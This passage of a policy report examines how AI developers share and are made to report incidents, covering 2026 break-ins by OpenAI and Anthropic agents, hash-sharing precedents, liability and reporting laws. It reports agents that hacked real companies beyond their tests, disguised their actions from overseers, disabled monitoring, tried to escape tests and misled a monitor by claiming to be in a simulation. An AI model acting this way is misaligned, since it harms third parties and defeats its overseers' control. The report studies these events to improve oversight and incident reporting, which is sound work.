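His complaint about the scope is convincing, because OpenAI chose the dates and an investigator should be able to follow the evidence outside them. The case for publishing everything is weaker. Hugging Face had asked for the record, but the agents had also used accounts on four other services, whose owners might not want the details online. Few readers could have coped with the full record. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. Those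 agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that the original agents had disguised, so readers would have needed to know that the record was partly false.

OpenAI could still have published a few dozen edited transcripts and the original prompt. That would have let other developers try the task on their own models, which was most of what they needed.

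### Anthropic publishes one transcript

On 30 July Anthropic promised to release, within a week, the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Anthropic (2026) announced the release in its assessment of 9 September. Unless an earlier version had already appeared, the transcript was about five weeks late.

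Redacting the other transcripts would have been difficult. In one incident, the made-up company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. Anyone who read the task could have identified the victim, so Anthropic would have had to change the name everywhere, including in Claude's reasoning. The transcripts of those runs presumably also contained passwords and customer data that Claude had extracted.

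Heavy redaction can also destroy the evidence that researchers need. The main question about Mythos 5 was whether it should have realised it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each result from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79 percent as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this for only 1 percent. An outsider repeating this comparison would need the web addresses and security certificates that a cautious lawyer might redact first.

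Other developers can cut the published transcript off just before a harmful action and see what their own models would do next. Anthropic did something similar with nine of its models. It also ran one of its monitoring systems on the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. Without the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Developers that rely on similar monitors can now test them on this real case.

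The transcript will lose some of its value as a test if it enters the training data of future models. A model might then stop at the right moment because it recognises a famous case, but fail in a slightly different one. Anthropic has released a version of Petri, the software it uses to build such scenarios, and kept a more elaborate version for its own tests. This division seems reasonable because other developers can use the released version to write new scenarios that no model has seen.

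### What older programmes shared

Companies that host pictures and videos have shared sensitive data for much longer than AI developers have. They mostly exchange hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file. A company can compare new uploads with a shared list of hashes to find known images of child abuse without receiving the images themselves, which are usually illegal to share. The hashing tool PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, can also match resized or slightly altered copies.

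The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, maintains lists with millions of hashes. An independent audit found that 99.99 percent of the images and videos it checked belonged on the centre's list. But companies can still make mistakes when they use hashes. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts in the European Union in the second half of 2021 for files it had matched with known abuse material, but human reviewers confirmed only 31 of the cases.

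Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database of terrorist material in 2016. It held about two million hashes by 2022, and the organisation that runs it later had around 30 member companies. It has attracted more criticism than the child abuse lists because terrorist material is harder to judge. A terrorist group's propaganda video can also be news, or evidence of a war crime. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned that such cooperation lets a few companies decide together what people may post, with little outside scrutiny. Outsiders cannot inspect the database to see how often it is wrong, and one company's mistake can spread to every other company that uses the database.

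Companies use Lantern to share information about people as well as files. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child abuse online, launched it in November 2023. If one company bans an account for grooming a child, it can pass on signals such as an email address or username so that others can look for the same person. In the pilot, links from the file-hosting company Mega led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. By the end of 2024, the 26 participating companies had shared about a million signals. They acted against roughly 100,000 accounts that year.

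These figures show that rivals can exchange sensitive data on a large scale, but not how many of the accounts belonged to innocent users or would have been caught anyway. Lantern tells companies to treat a signal as a reason to investigate, and to decide for themselves what to do. AI developers should treat a suspicious prompt the same way, since a security researcher and a criminal may type the same one.

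Hashes would be less useful against jailbreaks. An attacker can reword a prompt in many ways, and changing a single letter completely changes an ordinary hash. Developers also usually need the prompt itself to understand why it worked. The comparison with Lantern is weaker for transcripts too, because they may expose the sender's mistakes. But Lantern's annual totals show that a confidential exchange can publish its volume and results without revealing what companies shared, and the Forum has not published these figures for its own exchange.

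### After a public failure

Nobody seems to have measured whether publicised failures make developers share more or fewer datasets, but the summer's events led OpenAI and Anthropic to share records they would probably have kept private otherwise. The terms also improved. OpenAI first invited its reviewers for two days and limited them to events before 14 July, whereas Anthropic's agreement with METR started at eight weeks and covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic may have learned from the criticism of OpenAI, although it also had far fewer transcripts of actual break-ins to explain.

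A failure can also make data harder to share, because the records now contain victims' secrets and could become evidence against the developer. But some later redactions have other causes. In November, Anthropic removed a lot from a METR report on how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had also cited commercial sensitivity, along with the risk of misuse, for redacting a report on Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. METR could at least tell readers whether its findings depended on something Anthropic had removed, under the terms described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

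Reviewers may also change what they write for fear of discouraging developers, and those who need to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders after a serious incident. They said this concern had influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

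The terrorist hash database is a more encouraging case, because a very public failure led to more sharing. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The companies quickly added hashes of more than 800 versions of the video to their database, and later that year announced that an independent organisation would take over their joint work. But the video incriminated the gunman rather than Facebook, and Facebook lost nothing by helping YouTube block it. The case is therefore a better precedent for sharing attack prompts than for sharing transcripts of a developer's own models misbehaving.

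## How liability, competition law and mandatory reporting affect voluntary sharing

Other people can use a developer's honest account of a failure against it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. This information would be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to remove the details that other developers need most.

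### Lawsuits

In an American civil case, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. In August 2006 a Comair airliner crashed while trying to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. Victims' families sued and asked for safety reports that Comair's pilots had filed under its voluntary programme. In 2008 a federal court ordered the airline to hand them over. Congress had limited what the Federal Aviation Administration could release from such programmes, but the limit did not cover an airline's own copies, and the court declined to create a new protection for them.

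Another federal court had reached the opposite conclusion in 1997, in a case over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. It gave pilots' reports limited protection, which a plaintiff could overcome by showing enough need. Pilots therefore couldn't know in advance whether a court would protect what they wrote. AI developers are in a similar position, since no federal law specifically protects their incident reports from plaintiffs.

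Companies often try to protect an investigation by having a lawyer commission it, because communications made to obtain legal advice are privileged. That protection weakens once the report circulates. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a court ordered the bank to give plaintiffs a report by the security firm Mandiant. The bank would have needed such a report for business reasons anyway, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A developer that sent a similar report to five competitors would find it even harder to keep the report privileged.

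Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing reports or recommending improvements, for fear of losing the privilege. In those cases even the company's own engineers may not learn what went wrong.

In American courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. But most courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that explained why the repair was necessary. If a developer disconnects its test machines from the internet after an incident, that change is generally protected, but a memo about who left them connected may be used as evidence of negligence.

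### The hospital precedent

Hospitals have stronger protection than airlines. Under a 2005 federal law, a hospital can send accounts of medical errors to a patient safety organisation for analysis, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain this material. The protection doesn't cover ordinary medical records or information the hospital collects separately for other purposes.

Hospitals and patients have repeatedly gone to court over whether hospitals can withhold reports that state law also requires. Kentucky's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a hospital could not withhold an incident report that state rules required it to keep, even though it had put the report in its protected system. The court softened this position two years later. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the state constitution entitled patients to records of adverse incidents, regardless of which system the hospital had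 stored them in.

These disputes matter for AI because a state law requiring developers to report break-ins could lead a court to decide that a developer's private analysis of the same event is no longer confidential. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a short factual report and separately protecting the analysis.

### Regulators and prosecutors

A voluntary disclosure can lead to an investigation. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, although state emergency officials said the breach had not met their reporting threshold.

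On 5 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil work on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force's instructions emphasise misuse by criminals and foreign states but also cover fraud and other unlawful conduct by companies.

If an AI agent unexpectedly breaks into a computer system, its developer may not have committed a crime, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access. That defence is weaker if the developer saw earlier warnings and continued the test. The Justice Department offers leniency to companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage. But a report usually has to be voluntary to earn full leniency, so a reporting mandate could remove one reward for coming forward. The leniency policy also doesn't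 bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

### Securities claims

Investors can sue a listed company over false or misleading statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the main antifraud rule, investors can't sue over silence alone, but can sue if an omission makes the company's other statements misleading. A company that publishes nothing about its agents is therefore safer under that rule than one that discloses three break-ins and leaves out a fourth.

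Companies have some protection from liability for predictions if they include meaningful warnings. That protection does not cover statements about the past, and a warning can itself mislead. Facebook faced a lawsuit for describing misuse of its users' data as something that could happen when it had already happened. A developer could face a similar claim if it warns investors that its models "could" break into other companies when its logs contain evidence that they already have.

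Employees' frank internal messages about safety problems can also be used as evidence against their company. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds over its public statements about its security, quoting engineers' private messages about the weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024 and the commission dropped the rest in 2025, but only after two years of litigation.

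However, a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to disclose. Buyers can sue if its offering documents omit important facts that they should have included, and usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed for a public offering in autumn 2026, so its lawyers may have preferred to have its embarrassing incidents published beforehand.

### Competition law

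Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and exchanging information can be evidence of such an agreement. Sharing an attack prompt is unlikely to raise competition concerns. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical cybersecurity information should not raise them, because such information is very different from prices and business plans.

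Companies can breach competition law if they use a safety exchange to agree not to outdo one another. In 1969 the US government accused the large carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly through an agreement to share patents, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They and Daimler had held legitimate technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, but had also agreed not to clean it better than the law required.

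An AI exchange could restrict competition in the same way. Six developers may tell each other how their agents escaped a test. But if they also agree that none of them will publish such escapes, or that none will offer customers stronger monitoring, they are restricting competition. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement reduces this risk because its scope is narrow. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as limited to managing risks to national security and public safety.

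### A protection that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the broadest American protection for sharing. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of a cyberattack, or a defence against one, if they follow the act's rules. The act exempts such exchanges between competitors from federal competition law and limits how regulators can use what they receive. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

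The act would probably cover part of an incident involving AI agents, though it was not written for them. OpenAI could share details of the software flaw its agents exploited and the accounts they took over. Its claim to protection would be much weaker if it shared the agents' reasoning, the design of the test or the decision to continue after an alarm. The law therefore favours sharing what attackers do over sharing a company's own mistakes, as do the companies' commercial interests.

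The protection is also unreliable. The act expired on 30 September 2025 and was not renewed for about six weeks, during a government shutdown. It has now lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations support the extension, but the Senate's version stalled after a failed vote in July.

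Industry groups and federal officials have warned that a lapse in the act could discourage sharing, as The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026) reports. Nobody seems to have published counts of sharing from before, during and after the lapses, so this remains a prediction. A short lapse would also be a weak test, because companies might keep sharing if they expected Congress to restore the protection. The government's exchange of attack indicators had shrunk sharply by 2022, while the act was in force, so legal protection alone wasn't enough to sustain it.

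### What developers must report

Three American states have passed laws on reporting by frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that all three define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

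One of the EU AI Act's two reporting systems covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines, though Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models |
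|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

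California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, a developer has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

The EU's other set of rules covers AI used in high-risk settings such as hiring and medical devices. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, its reporting duty applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. For now, these rules add little to what the general-purpose rules require of a company like OpenAI.

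Another federal rule will require companies in 16 critical sectors to report substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It could cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. It will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The rule mainly concerns attacks on the reporting company's own systems, so it may produce more reports from companies attacked by AI agents than from the agents' developers.

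### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have counted

The state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. That harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused none of these harms.

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the breach might meet some of these conditions but probably not all. It arguably happened outside such a test, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. Whether it involved deception was doubtful, because nobody outside OpenAI knew if the agents had hidden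 what they were doing.

The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when the outside researchers at OpenAI found disguised actions in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. But the last condition is still difficult. An agent that can break into a company is more dangerous than one that can't, but causing 50 deaths would take several more steps.

On 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI and the researchers published their reports, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency services office told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". As Arnold and Llerena point out, the law's design is a problem because officials need an incident report to judge whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the law requires a report only if it was.

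Lawmakers had chosen a narrow definition. They weakened a provision on hacking so that it applied only when someone suffered physical harm, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that they also dropped an independent audit requirement. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI and others opposed that bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

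OpenAI did notify the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. European officials may therefore have received a formal report about an American company's attack on another company based in the United States, while California required none. But the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or that the developer share the lessons with its competitors. Google and Anthropic can therefore still depend on what OpenAI chooses to tell them, even when a regulator is well informed.

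### The White House demand

Until October 2026 the Trump administration relied on voluntary cooperation. An executive order in June did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on audits and safety standards, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

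On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the leaders of the new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues, who published the full statement, noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish companies that ignored it.

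The demand appears to have little legal force of its own. Officials can't normally create a binding duty with a press statement, and this one cited no law that requires disclosure. But the people who issued it include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, so a developer that defied them could face an investigation under existing law or lose government business.

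Companies also had to guess what "immediately" meant. Eleven days after the demand, OpenAI told the public that its agents had disabled monitoring, though it may have told officials sooner.

The task force met formally on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system through which developers can report incidents. Two days after the meeting, the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, raised the possibility of mandatory reporting and said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on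 the Beat’*.

By November the emphasis had moved towards incentives. At a meeting on 12 November, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg story carried by the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. A Reuters story carried by CNA instead describes options for protecting critical infrastructure providers that come forward. The difference matters because a power company attacked by an AI agent needs different protection from the agent's developer. Neither account describes a binding rule, so a developer would be unwise to rely on this meeting and report more candidly.

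Congress could settle the matter. Freedman and Hadfield support a bill on outside verification, the FRONTIER Act, but it does not appear to have become law.

### What a mandate could fix

Arnold and Llerena argue that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. The senator's letter to Meta, for example, came only after the company had confirmed its incident. If every developer had to report, none would stand out for doing so. A California State Senate press release made a similar case for SB 53, which was meant to turn existing voluntary commitments into "a level playing field".

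Mandatory reporting could also cover companies that would otherwise keep quiet. Under a rule with a 15-day deadline and a definition of reportable incidents that included Gemini's break-ins, Google would have had to tell officials about them by mid-August, about a month before it confirmed them publicly.

A mandatory reporting rule works only if companies fear the penalty for breaking it. Suppose the authorities have a 10 percent chance of discovering a concealed incident. A maximum fine of $1 million then costs the company $100,000 on average, which may be less than it would spend on lawyers to prepare the report. With the same chance of discovery, a fine of 3 percent of revenue would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue $30 million on average. California may already have this problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear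 to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### How a mandate could backfire

At General Motors, a legal duty to report defects did not produce timely reports, and it may have encouraged the company to keep its records vague. American carmakers must tell the safety regulator about a dangerous defect within five working days of identifying it. GM employees knew for about a decade that some ignition switches could shut off the engine, and with it the airbags, before the company recalled the cars in 2014. Regulators then published a 2008 GM training presentation that gave employees 69 words to avoid in writing, including "defect", "dangerous" and "deathtrap".

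An AI developer can also choose not to look for incidents. State and EU reporting deadlines start when a company discovers or becomes aware of one. Suppose searching old transcripts costs a developer 0.5 and has a 30 percent chance of finding a break-in. If the developer finds one, it can make a repair worth 4 to the company, but reporting the break-in costs 10 in lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. Without a mandate, the developer can search and keep the result private.

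| Rule | Value of searching | Value of not searching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 0 | Searches, may stay silent |
| Duty to report | 0.3 × (4 − 10) − 0.5 = −2.3 | 0 | Does not search |
| Duty to report, with protection that cuts the loss to 2 | 0.3 × (4 − 2) − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0 | Searches and reports |
| Duty to report, with a penalty of 3 for not searching | −2.3 | −3 | Searches and reports |

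The numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that the company obeys the rule, and it leaves out the chance that a victim finds the break-in first, which would give the company more reason to search. Still, it shows why a duty to report is incomplete without either a duty to search or protection for what a search finds. Arnold and Llerena identify a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only what an assessment reveals, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one.

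A badly designed reporting mandate could discourage voluntary work like Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, in which each finding made the company look worse.

### Combining duties with protection

European aviation has tried to avoid this problem since November 2015, when Regulation 376/2014 began to apply. Pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report listed events within 72 hours, and their organisation normally has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. They can report other events through a separate voluntary channel. When a report reveals a real or potential risk, the organisation has 30 days to send its preliminary analysis and should normally finish the analysis within three months.

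In return, employers may not punish people for what they report, and governments generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they learned of only from the report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor could bring another case like the one against the Dutch controllers.

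This resembles Denmark's earlier law, after which reports rose sharply. The regulation is harder to evaluate because European countries started with different systems, and more reports could reflect more flights or better software. Still, regulators have run mandatory and voluntary reporting together for years without the voluntary part disappearing. Wei and Heim discuss combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels for AI. But the European rules mainly protect individuals, and regulators can still make an airline fix its problems. An AI developer worried about a lawsuit would want protection for the company.

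The American rule on critical sectors offers a better model for companies. Under its underlying law, plaintiffs cannot obtain a required report or use it as evidence, and nobody can sue a company merely for submitting one. Victims can still sue over the incident and use other evidence. A similar law for AI would have let OpenAI give officials a full account of the July attack, and Hugging Face could still have sought compensation using its own logs.

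GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would include most of the summer's break-ins. It also wants developers to preserve specified records and officials to have better ways to tell whose agent was responsible, so that companies would have less reason to expect they could keep incidents hidden. Finally, it proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences.

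If agents try to escape in 1.5 percent of certain tests, a separate report for each of these near misses would overwhelm officials. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that companies can anonymise and combine, with quick notices for the few incidents that need an urgent response. A developer could then report every six months how often its agents tried to escape, and describe only the new methods in detail.

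GovAI's independent investigations would fill a different gap. According to Mission Local, the researchers who examined OpenAI's transcripts had agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards worked or how it had responded. An investigator with legal powers would not have to accept such terms. American aviation again offers a precedent. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a damages case, though they can use much of the factual evidence its investigators collect, so the companies involved risk somewhat less by helping to find the cause.

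Officials would also have to pass on what they learn. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what an agency can share from companies' assessments of their unreleased models, so a warning could be "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". GovAI proposes that developers be required to plan fixes, that someone check they made them, and that other companies be told what went wrong.

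A safe harbour would be too generous if it rewarded companies for reporting an incident that a journalist was about to publish. An AI law could set a deadline for earning protection, as Denmark's law does, and could also require the developer to report before anyone else exposed the incident. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests another incentive, in which developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Someone would still have to decide what good faith means when a company reports nothing, and the best evidence would be whether the company had looked for incidents.
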